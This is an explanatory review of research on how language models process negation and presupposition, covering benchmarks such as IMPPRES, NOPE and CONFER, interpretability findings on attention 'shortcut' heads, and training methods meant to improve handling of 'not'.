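The exception is MoNLI, which tests whether models recognize that negation reverses some inferences: owning a dog entails owning a mammal, but not owning a dog doesn't entail not owning a mammal. Truong and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT applied the affirmative rule to the negated sentences. They warn that their findings might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT did well on difficult items in a small trial.

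*Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether models could tell if negated statements about geography were true. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, which had no instruction tuning, judged all of them correctly.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Producing an answer to a negated question remains much harder. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of prompts by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions and completions from six existing benchmarks. They asked a model the original and negated questions separately, then counted how often the second answer differed from the first when the first was correct. For example, a model that correctly answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give a different answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

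| Model | Correct on the original question (%) | Then changed its answer under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 |

The models therefore repeated their answers in 37 to 71% of cases. Llama and OLMo take only text, so their averages leave out two benchmarks with images. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the reverse of the trend in GPT-Neo. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

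Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. Repetition also depended on what Yoon and colleagues call *negation bias*, a model's tendency to give the same favourite answer to many negated questions of one type. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital is more likely to repeat "Paris" when the country is France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when its favourite differed from the original answer, but in 34% when the two were the same.

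How much this shows depends on whether anybody would ask such a question. An ordinary speaker who wants the name of a city other than Madrid doesn't say "What is not the capital of Spain?", since almost anything is a correct answer. A cooperative listener might assume the speaker misspoke and reply "Madrid". The benchmark contains even stranger questions, such as "What is never the capital of India?" Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to check every item, but told it to judge grammaticality, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", so the check did nothing to remove odd questions.

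Some of the repetition may therefore be charitable repair, in which the model treats "not" as a mistake. The link with confidence doesn't rule this out, because a familiar question is also the easiest to recognize despite a typo. Two other results suggest that repair isn't the full explanation. First, repair doesn't explain negation bias. Second, one of the six benchmarks uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___", which have a more ordinary form and offer less to repair, yet all eight models changed their answers less often on these than on the benchmark of short factual questions. This second result is weak evidence, because the two benchmarks contain different facts and the unfinished statements bring back the problem of what people write after "not". People's answers to the same questions would be better evidence.

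The 37 to 71% seems best read as the rate at which models fail a literal and unusual instruction, and errors on "not" are probably less common in ordinary prose. The weakness also appears in more natural tasks. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, found that models struggle to detect fabricated content in negated text. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when a simple negation expressed the prohibition. The same paper reports that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the negation was expressed by a prefix or the word "not", even though the meaning was the same.

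### Reacting to "not" and still getting it wrong

A wrong answer could mean that the model never registered the "not", or that it registered the word but something else outweighed it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by looking inside six base models of roughly 7 billion parameters.

These models are *transformers*, which represent each token as a vector and update that vector through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a small network called an *MLP* transforms the result. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities.

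The test used 648 pairs of prompts. The positive prompt $P_+$ might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", with "frog" as the correct answer $y_+$. The negated prompt $P_-$ replaces "indeed" with "not", and its correct answer $y_-$ is "dog". Write $\ell_P(t)$ for the logit of word $t$ after prompt $P$, and define the lead of the negated answer as

$$\Delta(P) = \ell_P(y_-) - \ell_P(y_+).$$

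*Negative accuracy* is the share of pairs with $\Delta(P_-) > 0$, meaning that the model scores "dog" above "frog" after the negated prompt. *Sensitivity* is the share with $\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$, meaning that the negation shifts the scores toward "dog", whether or not it puts "dog" ahead. If "frog" leads "dog" by 6 after the positive prompt and by 1 after the negated one, the pair fails on accuracy but counts as a success for sensitivity.

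The six models' accuracy was above 91% on positive prompts but between 45 and 58% on negative ones. Their sensitivity, which counts even the slightest shift in the right direction, was between 95 and 98%. The models almost always responded to "not", but the response was often too small to change the answer.

The probes in *Represented but misread* provide a different kind of evidence for this. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to see what information they contain. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones perfectly in every model, yet the base version of OLMo 2 barely used this information in its answers, and the base version of Apertus tended to get the order backwards. Both answered "False" almost every time. OLMo 2 is also one of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, with an accuracy of 54.0% and a sensitivity of 97.8%. Qwen3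 base judged negated statements perfectly, but when it had to produce a word to complete a negated prompt, it picked the right one only 55.7% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads in the middle and late layers. From a chosen layer onward, they let the last position attend only to the first token and itself, so those heads could not bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, from 50.5 to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9% in Mistral. The disabled heads, which the researchers call *shortcut* heads, had been promoting words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". The reported gains are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong.

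OLMo 2's training history suggests that its accuracy near 50% on negated prompts did not come from guessing between two words. In copies of the model saved during training, accuracy on these prompts first fell sharply and later recovered to its final level. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%. OLMo 2 seems to have learned first which words go together and later, in part, how "not" affects them.

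For Llama 3.1, Zhou and colleagues reconstructed the following sequence:

1. By about layer 4, attention has copied information about "not" to the position of the phrase it negates, such as "amphibian".
2. Around layer 14, other attention heads carry a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the last position. Disabling attention there sharply lowers accuracy.
3. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn this into specific candidates. For "not a gas", the attention output in step 2 favours "solid", and a later MLP component favours "metal" and "silver".
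4. From about layer 17, shortcut heads add support for the words that go with the unnegated phrase, such as "frog". The final answer depends on which contribution is larger.

### Construction and suppression

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that points towards mammals, which Zhou and colleagues call *construction*. Or it could activate animals in general and suppress the amphibians, which they call *suppression*. They found both and argue that construction dominates. They used another language model to check whether the ten words that each middle-layer attention output promoted most included any related to the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not a gas". At least one layer had such a word in over 80% of examples. Words related to the original concept, such as "gas", appeared among the most suppressed words in just over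 30%. Counting a match in any one of nine layers is a generous criterion, but it applied to both percentages.

Yoon and colleagues describe something closer to suppression. In Gemma 3 12B, information about "not" passes first into the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of") and from there to the final token. It then has three effects:

- Some heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens retrieval of "Madrid". In one such head, the share of attention going to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.
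- Other heads strengthen the general category, so that the model still expects a city.
- A small set of MLP neurons promotes favoured members of that category, such as "Paris".

The two teams disagree about where the replacement comes from. In the construction account, it depends on what the prompt negates, so "not a gas" leads to solids and "not in Asia" leads to America. In Yoon's account, the model favours much the same replacements whichever city the prompt excludes, and doesn't reliably check them against the excluded answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to a separate set of heads that overrides a negation the model processed correctly, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak or that favours the answer it should exclude.

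Differences between the prompts may account for much of this. "Not a gas" has a natural counterpart that a model can represent ("solid"), and so does "not near the ocean" ("inland"). "Not the capital of Spain" has no such counterpart, so a model has little to construct and may fall back on a default. Zhou and colleagues also studied base models, while Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned ones. Yoon's account has its best support in Gemma. Subtracting the average effect of negation from the final token's vector restored the original answer in 42% of cases in Gemma 3 12B, up from 5% with no intervention. It made practically no difference at the layer used for the equivalent test in Llama 3.1. Neither account yet explains how language models handle "not" in general.

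Which account is right could matter for learning. If a model constructs a representation of "doesn't keep bees", training could attach that representation to Odile Brask. If the model only suppresses an answer it would otherwise retrieve, a denial about a stranger gives it nothing to suppress, because it has no stored answer about whether she keeps bees. This is a conjecture from the two accounts, and neither team tested it.

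### Teaching a model what "not" does

Ordinary training on a negated sentence can push in an unhelpful direction. Training on "Humans do not have a rational soul" raises the probability of "soul" after "do not have a rational". Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, turned this around with an *unlikelihood* loss, which penalizes a model for giving a chosen word a high probability:

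$$L_{UL}(x_u) = -\log\bigl(1 - p(x_u \mid x_{1:T})\bigr)$$

Here $x_u$ is the word to discourage and $x_{1:T}$ is the whole input. The loss is about 2.3 if the model gives "soul" a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.1.

Applying this to arbitrary negated sentences would be a mistake, since many of them are true. Hosseini and colleagues therefore took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them automatically, and showed the model both versions together: "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." If the first sentence is true, "soul" must be wrong in the second. To keep the model from just avoiding repetition, they also included pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first unchanged, and on those pairs they penalized any departure from the original model's predictions.

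This training cut BERT's average error on negated LAMA from 9% to 4% and left its performance on the original facts almost unchanged. On inference tests with added negation, accuracy rose by nine percentage points on RTE but by less than two on SNLI and MNLI. The method gave no clear gain on a larger version of BERT. Most of the improvement on negated LAMA disappeared without the first sentence as a reference, which suggests that BERT had mainly learned not to complete a denial with what the previous sentence asserted.

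Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, further on two tasks that need no human labels and don't single out wrong words. In one, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. In the other, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second actually followed the first. The false pairs are made by adding a negation to the real second sentence or removing one from it. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images" in the real pair and by "It displayed some images" in the false one. This second task directly rewards the model for recognizing how negation changes a passage's meaning.

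Accuracy on CondaQA rose by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the model and task. CondaQA asks questions about a passage and about edited versions of it, some with the negation removed or its scope changed. The smaller RoBERTa model gained most, rising from 48.2% to 57.3%. On a stricter score, which counts only questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the passage, the same model rose from 2.4% to only 17.6%.

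Tan and Blanco extended the next-sentence task to 214 negation cues and to Llama and Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters. Examples with negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable" and "careless", helped more than examples with single words such as "not". On CondaQA, for instance, the larger BERT model rose from 46.8% to 50.1% with the prefix and suffix examples and to 48.3% with the single-word examples. This is a little surprising, since most earlier work had focused on "not" and "never".

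Yoon and colleagues tried several training methods on Gemma 3 12B and found a weakness in the unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of the wrong answer without favouring any right one. After unlikelihood training on short factual questions, the model changed its answer in almost every case, but only 54% of the replacements were the right kind of answer. With standard finetuning on example answers, the model still produced the right kind of answer but kept repeating the same few.

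Their own method starts from the change that negation already causes in the model and exaggerates it. With $z(x)$ for the original logits and $z(x^{\text{neg}})$ for the negated ones, the training target is

$$\tilde z(\beta) = z(x) + \beta\,\bigl[z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\bigr], \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

They choose the smallest $\beta$ at which some other token beats the original answer by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on held-out factual questions and from 47% to 85% on the five other benchmarks, with little loss of general ability. Training worked by amplifying a response the model already had, which fits with the high sensitivity figures.

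### From reading a denial to learning from one

All of these tests put "not" in the prompt and rely on knowledge the model learned elsewhere. A model learned from many affirmative sentences that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and the tests check whether a single "not" in the prompt changes its answer appropriately. When a model learns from a denial, the "not" is in the training text instead. The later question ("Does Odile Brask keep bees?") contains no "not", and the model may have no earlier knowledge that conflicts with the denial. A model could therefore fail every test above because its knowledge of Madrid is so strong, yet still learn correctly that Odile has no bees. It could also pass them all but learn only an association between Odile and bees from the training text.

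The probing shows that the information needed for the commitment prediction is usually present. If "not" changes the model's internal state at the word "amphibian" by layer 4, then training can in principle store "keeps bees" and "doesn't keep bees" differently. But training can more easily rely on the shortcut heads. A component that promotes "bees" whenever Odile is mentioned helps to predict "Odile Brask does not keep bees", so training will strengthen it even though it ignores the "not". This is a plausible mechanism for the mention prediction, though the probing results can't show how large the effect would be.

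In one small experiment, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites. Half of the sentences had the form "*x* is good" and half the form "*x* is not bad". For 70% of the subjects, the training data included all the true sentences of both kinds. For the rest, it included only the affirmative ones or only the negated ones, and the model had to infer the others.

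The model reproduced the sentences it had trained on, including negated ones, with an accuracy of 0.9, but its accuracy was 0.2 on sentences it had to infer. It could complete "*x* is not ___" when it had seen statements of what *x* is not, but it rarely inferred from them what *x* is. Kassner and Schütze suspect that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text, but they made up half of this corpus, so rarity can't be the whole reason. When the researchers then trained the model on labelled examples to classify sentences as true or false, it classified unseen sentences with 100% accuracy.

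This pattern matches the text-type prediction, in which a model learns the content of such sentences without changing its answers to other questions. But it is weak support, because this model started with no English and had to learn from the corpus alone that "good" and "bad" are opposites. A modern model has already learned English, including such opposites, before its first sentence about Odile Brask.

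## Presuppositions under negation

A model that overlooks the "not" in a sentence will answer wrongly about the main clause but correctly about a presupposition. "Odile Brask has stopped keeping bees" and "Odile Brask hasn't stopped keeping bees" both convey that she used to keep them, so a model that skips the negation will still say that she did. Yoon and colleagues found that models often repeat an answer after someone adds "not" to the question. A correct answer about a presupposition is therefore weak evidence that a model understands presuppositions under negation, unless we also know that it registered the negation.

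### A worked example

In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) built this check into a test called IMPPRES. Each item is a natural language inference (NLI) pair, made up of a premise and a hypothesis to judge against it. Presuppositions count as entailed. A program generated the sentences by filling in templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. This produced some odd sentences, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta", but kept related sentences almost identical in wording.

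One set of sentences starts from "Jo's cat yawned", which presupposes that Jo has a cat. These are the correct labels for all 19 pairs in the set:

| Premise | Jo has a cat | Jo doesn't have a cat | Amy has a cat | Control: Jo's cat yawned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo's cat yawned. | entailed | contradicted | neutral | (not used) |
| Jo's cat didn't yawn. | entailed | contradicted | neutral | contradicted |
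| It's possible that Jo's cat yawned. | entailed | contradicted | neutral | neutral |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | entailed | contradicted | neutral | neutral |
| If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK. | entailed | contradicted | neutral | neutral |

The last column shows whether the model treats the operator as cancelling ordinary entailments. A model that ignores "not" will predict that "Jo's cat didn't yawn" entails "Jo's cat yawned", and so fail the control.

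The plain sentence in the first row matters too. If a model doesn't infer from "Jo's cat yawned" that Jo has a cat, but does infer it from "Jo's cat didn't yawn", then whatever it is doing isn't projection. Jeretič and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer under an operator only if the model met two conditions on the same set of sentences:

- it labelled the control for that operator correctly;
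- it inferred the presupposition from the plain sentence.

Consider four imaginary models that all infer from the plain sentence that Jo has a cat, and what each would conclude from "Jo's cat didn't yawn":

| Model | Jo has a cat | Jo's cat yawned |
|---|---|---|
| ignores "not" | entailed (right) | entailed (wrong) |
| lets "not" cancel everything | neutral (wrong) | contradicted (right) |
| tracks projection | entailed (right) | contradicted (right) |
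| understands "not", but answers "entailed" wherever it sees "Jo's cat" | entailed (right) | contradicted (right) |

The first model fails the control, and the second meets both conditions but gets the presupposition wrong. The last two models give the same answers, so IMPPRES can't separate them. In every IMPPRES premise, the presupposition survives. This is true even of the "if" sentences, because the trigger is always in the "if" clause, and under Karttunen's rule every presupposition in that clause survives. A model that has learned to infer the presupposition from the trigger word, wherever it appears, would therefore get a perfect score. To detect such a model, we need sentences that contain a trigger but don't carry the presupposition.

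### Results by trigger

Jeretič and colleagues trained three models on MultiNLI, a large general collection of NLI pairs, and then tested them. The first was BERT. The second was InferSent, which processes the words in order but is much simpler than BERT. The third was a bag-of-words model, which adds up the vectors for the words in each sentence and so can't distinguish "Jo saw Amy" from "Amy saw Jo".

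BERT correctly labelled every negated control and most of the other controls, while the two simpler models scored at or below chance. On plain sentences, BERT's results depended heavily on the trigger. It always inferred that Bill has a handyman from "Bill's handyman won", and that Lucille went to Spain from "Only Lucille went to Spain". It almost never inferred from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers bloomed.

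On the items that met both conditions, BERT inferred the presupposition at least 80% of the time, whichever operator was present. The bag-of-words model did so at least 90% of the time, even though it can't represent what a "not" applies to. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that word order hardly matters here, because a trigger usually carries its presupposition wherever it appears. The filtering is another reason to discount the result. It works item by item, so a model that guesses among three labels will pass about a third of the controls by luck, and those items stay in. The conditions are informative only for a model that does well on the controls overall, and here only BERT does.

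BERT was also the only model that reliably classified "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Jo doesn't have a cat" as contradictory. But no model was reliably better than chance when the second sentence was "Amy has a cat".

In *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, Kabbara and Cheung (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa in the same way and reported accuracy for each trigger. The figures cover all of a trigger's pairs, without the filtering, so guessing would give about 33%.

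| Trigger | Example and presupposition | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive | Bill's handyman won. (Bill has a handyman.) | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| Embedded question | Sue learned why Candice testified. (Candice testified.) | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| "It is X who", existence | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. (Someone did.) | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| "Only" | Only Lucille went to Spain. (Lucille went.) | 62.3 | 55.0 |
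| "All" with a number | All six roses that bloomed died. (Exactly six bloomed.) | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| "Both" | Both flowers that bloomed died. (Exactly two bloomed.) | 32.6 | 49.1 |
| Change-of-state verb | The cat escaped. (It used to be captive.) | 30.4 | 36.1 |
| "It is X who", uniqueness | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. (Only one person did.) | 11.1 | 26.7 |

BERT performed near chance on change-of-state verbs, which are closely related to "stop". In a sample of these items, Kabbara and Cheung found that BERT treated "Rene might have hidden" as entailing "Rene hid". When the two sentences shared a verb like this, BERT answered "entailed" 85% of the time, and that answer was always wrong. These pairs are control items, and because BERT failed them for this trigger, its answers about the presupposition can't show whether it tracks projection.

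Kabbara and Cheung also replaced the names in the premises, so that a sentence about Rose's bird became one about somebody else's and no longer supported "Rose has a bird". On the possessive items, BERT's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 26.3%, and RoBERTa's from 64.8% to 22.6%. When they instead shuffled all the words at random and kept the old labels, both models still scored over 50%. These results fit the trouble with "Amy has a cat". The models' answers reflected whether the text mentioned the right kind of possession, but often not who owned it.

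In another alteration, the researchers deleted the possessed noun, turning "Alice's painting is amazing" into "Alice is amazing". The hypothesis, "Alice has a painting", should then be neutral. Accuracy dropped to 62.4% for BERT and 35.2% for RoBERTa, and Kabbara and Cheung conclude that the models failed to detect the deletion. But of the 707 original pairs that BERT labeled entailments, only four kept that label after the deletion. Most of its errors were on pairs it labeled contradictions both before and after. BERT's entailment labels therefore did depend on the phrase that carried the presupposition. However, the deletion removed both the possessive and the word that premise and hypothesis shared, so we can't tell which of the two those labels depended on.

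### Sentences that people wrote

Human ratings show that projection is a matter of degree, but IMPPRES takes its labels from linguistic theory, which treats it as all-or-nothing. For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings instead. They took sentences from a large corpus of American English, each with the two sentences before it, and kept 1,279 passages covering ten types of trigger. For each passage, they wrote out the presupposition and a negated version (or an affirmative one if the original was already negative). Five people rated how likely each presupposition was to be true, from "impossible" to "certain". The researchers converted these ratings to NLI labels and used the majority label.

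The table shows the percentage of cases in which negating the sentence changed the majority label. "Lost" means readers inferred the presupposition only from the affirmative version, and "gained" means they inferred it only from the negated one.

| Trigger type | Unchanged | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time clauses ("before being swept by the Braves") | 96.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Number words ("both protagonists") | 95.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
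| "It is X that" | 88.3 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Embedded questions ("see how you can") | 82.1 | 12.6 | 5.3 |
| "Re-" verbs ("reconnects") | 78.6 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Comparatives ("a bigger problem than") | 76.1 | 5.4 | 17.4 |
| Verbs like "begin" | 74.8 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Change-of-state verbs ("snap into focus") | 73.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |
| Verbs like "manage to" | 70.0 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| Verbs with a clause ("realize that") | 31.3 | 62.7 | 3.0 |

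Verbs that take a clause are a special case, because Parrish and colleagues deliberately included "say" and "think". For the other nine types, readers mostly behaved as the theory predicts, with some exceptions. Readers inferred from "Brother S burst into tears" that he hadn't been crying before, but they were less sure after "Brother S didn't burst into tears", perhaps because a person can cry softly first and burst into tears later. The opposite can happen with comparatives. Readers told that ecosystem type is a stronger predictor than sequence quality didn't conclude that sequence quality is a predictor, presumably because it might be useless.

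Parrish and colleagues then tested RoBERTa and the larger DeBERTa, after training both on four NLI datasets. Accuracy depended on what negation did to the human inference:

| Human readers inferred the presupposition from | Version | RoBERTa (%) | DeBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both versions | affirmative | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| both versions | negated | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| the affirmative version only | affirmative | 80.6 | 81.8 |
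| the affirmative version only | negated | 32.7 | 32.1 |
| the negated version only | affirmative | 35.1 | 38.9 |
| the negated version only | negated | 68.4 | 68.9 |

Both models scored above 88% on cases where the presupposition projects. When negation cancels the inference, they were right about the negated sentence less than a third of the time. They mostly answered as if the trigger alone determined whether the inference holds.

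We can estimate how far the models ignored negation. A model that ignored it completely would give the same answer to both versions of a sentence. When the correct answers differ, it could get only one right, so its accuracies on the two versions would add up to at most 100%. For sentences where negation cancels the inference, DeBERTa's accuracies add up to 113.9%, so it must have got both versions right for between 13.9% and 32.1% of these sentences. DeBERTa therefore took some account of negation, but it usually failed to recognize when negation changed the answer.

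About two fifths of the cancelled cases probably involve verbs that take a clause, if the ten types were roughly equally common. Some of DeBERTa's errors may therefore come from treating "doesn't say" like "doesn't realize" rather than from missing something subtle in the context. Parrish and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of error.

They tested whether the models answered "entailed" whenever the two sentences shared many words. For 200 passages, they wrote a false near-copy of the presupposition. For example, they paired "Women from both sides of town formed a mothers group" with the hypothesis "There are three sides of town". Accuracy fell for every model, but much less for RoBERTa and DeBERTa than for simpler models, so shared words can't explain most of those two models' success.

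PROPRES, a 2023 dataset by Asami and Sugawara, combines six presupposition triggers with five sentence environments in about 12,000 pairs. Human judgments varied for some combinations, and DeBERTa, the best model tested, did not fully reproduce this variation. *There is No Spoon* extends the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using sentences such as "Neo bends the spoon", which presupposes that there is a spoon. All three models were sensitive to this kind of presupposition across different sentence structures, though the effect differed markedly in strength and consistency between models.

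### Conditionals that block the presupposition

A model that takes every trigger as a cue that its presupposition holds should fail on Karttunen's filters, words such as "if" that can block a presupposition. "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party" contains the phrase "his daughter", but doesn't presuppose that he has one. *Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu et al., 2025) introduces a dataset of 3,600 conditionals with two types of trigger, "again" and possessives, and varies how the "if" clause relates to the presupposition of the main clause.

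The table shows the percentage of possessive items that each of three models labelled correctly. RoBERTa was trained on MultiNLI, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B were given a written instruction without examples.

| The "if" clause | Example | Presupposition survives? | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| states the presupposition | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party. | no | 49 | 66 | 75 |
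| entails it | If the king has a son over 30, the king's son is bald. | no | 43 | 72 | 86 |
| follows from it | If John has children, he'll bring his four-year-old daughter. | no | 47 | 72 | 75 |
| makes it likely | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | debatable | 71 | 52 | 41 |
| is unrelated to it | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up. | yes | 85 | 54 | 12 |

RoBERTa did well where the presupposition survives and badly where the "if" clause blocks it, which is what we'd expect if it treated the possessive as a cue that the presupposition holds. Llama showed the opposite pattern because it answered "neutral" to nearly everything. Neither model distinguished the two cases well. GPT-4o did better on possessives, but with "again" it was right 92% of the time when the "if" clause stated the presupposition and only 35% when the clause was unrelated to it.

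The instruction may have contributed to those "neutral" answers. It told the models to answer "entailed" only if the hypothesis "must always be true" whenever the premise is. Someone who takes that literally might answer "neutral" because a speaker can mention John's sister while wrongly believing he has one. Giving the models one example of each kind of sentence raised GPT-4o's score on the unrelated "again" items to 51%, but barely changed Llama's.

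### The proviso problem

The right answer for some conditionals is hard to determine because a well-known theory of filtering and ordinary readers disagree. Anyone who hears "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" concludes that Theo has a wife. Karttunen's 1973 rule gives the same result, since hating sonnets doesn't entail being married. But the rule only describes what "if" does, without explaining why. Later theorists wanted to derive it from how people interpret a conditional.

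Suppose a hearer already accepts some background information $C$. To interpret "if A, then B", the hearer first adds A to it as a supposition, then interprets B against the result. If B presupposes $p$, then $p$ has to follow from $C$ and A together. That is the same as requiring that $C$ entail the conditional "if A, then $p$":

$$C \cup \{A\} \models p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C \models (A \to p)$$

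This explains filtering. In the sentence about Guy's daughter, A and $p$ are the same, so the requirement is "if Guy has a daughter, he has a daughter". That is true whatever $C$ contains, so the hearer doesn't have to assume anything. But in Theo's case, the requirement is only "if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife", which is much weaker than what people conclude. Geurts named this mismatch the *proviso problem* in 1996, and linguists haven't agreed on a solution.

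Sometimes the weaker conclusion seems right. "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" may suggest only that John has a wetsuit if he is a diver. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a probabilistic explanation of the difference, in which hearers compare how likely $p$ is in general with how likely it is if A holds. Being a diver makes owning a wetsuit far more likely, so hearers accept the weaker, conditional conclusion. Taste in poetry has no bearing on marriage, so it would be strange for a speaker to know only that Theo has a wife *if* he hates sonnets. The hearer concludes that the speaker simply knows Theo has a wife.

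*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers match the theory or human judgments. The test used 900 conditionals from CONFER, each with a human label of "entailed" and a theory label of "neutral". RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained only on MultiNLI, matched the human label on all 900.

This is less impressive than it sounds. The human labels came from a single linguist's annotations in CONFER rather than a new experiment with ordinary readers. More importantly, all 900 labels were the same, so a model that always answered "entailed" would also have scored 100%.

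The same study then tested items in which the trigger phrase no longer supported the hypothesis. "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" became "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit", while the hypothesis was still "Matt has a wetsuit". The label should change to "neutral", but RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave that label in only 24 to 52% of cases. After further training on CONFER, all four models in the study, which included small versions of Llama and Gemma, scored below 4% on the items with "again". In a typical item of this kind, the model must judge whether a sentence about never watching *Titanic* again shows that Nadia has seen *Star Wars*. Llama was a partial exception, scoring over 80% on one group of possessive items.

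The extra training also taught the models a false rule, that an "if" clause about a related topic always blocks the presupposition of "again". It does in some CONFER sentences, but "If Sarah attends a movie festival, she'll never watch *Star Wars* again" still presupposes that she has watched it before. After the training, most of the models answered "neutral" to this sentence. Three of the four got fewer than 15% of such items right, though every model except Gemma had scored above 80% before.

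### What people did with the wetsuits

Azin, Yu and colleagues collected the missing human data. They wrote 90 conditionals with possessives, varying how likely the possession was in general and how relevant the "if" clause was to it. A separate group of 30 people first rated these likelihoods. Then 120 participants and four models rated how likely each presupposition was to be true, on a scale from 0 to 7.

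The probabilistic explanation predicts higher ratings after an irrelevant "if" clause, since the hearer accepts the presupposition outright. Instead, irrelevant clauses lowered the ratings substantially, especially for unlikely possessions. People gave their highest ratings, about 5.3, to likely possessions, such as a college student's smartphone, after a relevant clause. Readers may have answered with the "if" clause still in mind, so that supposing Jack to be a diver made his wetsuit more likely. Or they may have found "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" so odd that they doubted she had a wetsuit, much as hearers balk at a reference to Fred's submarine. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

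These are the models' average ratings, without any added context:

| Model | Relevant clause | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |

Llama and Qwen rated the relevant items above the irrelevant ones, as people did, and their ratings of individual sentences correlated weakly with the human ones (0.21 and 0.25). GPT-5 and Gemini rated the irrelevant items higher, as the probabilistic explanation predicts, but neither model's ratings correlated significantly with the human ones. The researchers point out that GPT-5 gave 6 to both Jack's wetsuit and Sara's, citing the possessive, and take this as reliance on a lexical cue. Under the theory, however, "her wetsuit" is a good reason to think that Sara has one. A model that disagrees with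 human readers may therefore still be tracking projection, and this experiment can't fully separate disagreement from a failure to track it. Atwell, Simons and Alikhani (2025), in *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments*, also found that models' judgments differ from people's, partly because of gender and political ideology.

### Tracking projection or following a cue

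The evidence suggests that the older NLI models use the trigger phrase as a cue for entailment. BERT passed the controls for negation, so it didn't succeed with possessives under "not" just by ignoring the word. But RoBERTa and DeBERTa kept answering "entailed" when context or an "if" clause removed the presupposition, and often when the trigger phrase was about the wrong person. The evidence on larger models is thinner and less consistent. GPT-4o partly distinguished conditionals that block a presupposition from those that don't, which it couldn't have done using the cue alone. GPT-5, the most capable model in these studies, wasn't tested on sentences in which the "if" clause clearly blocks the presupposition.

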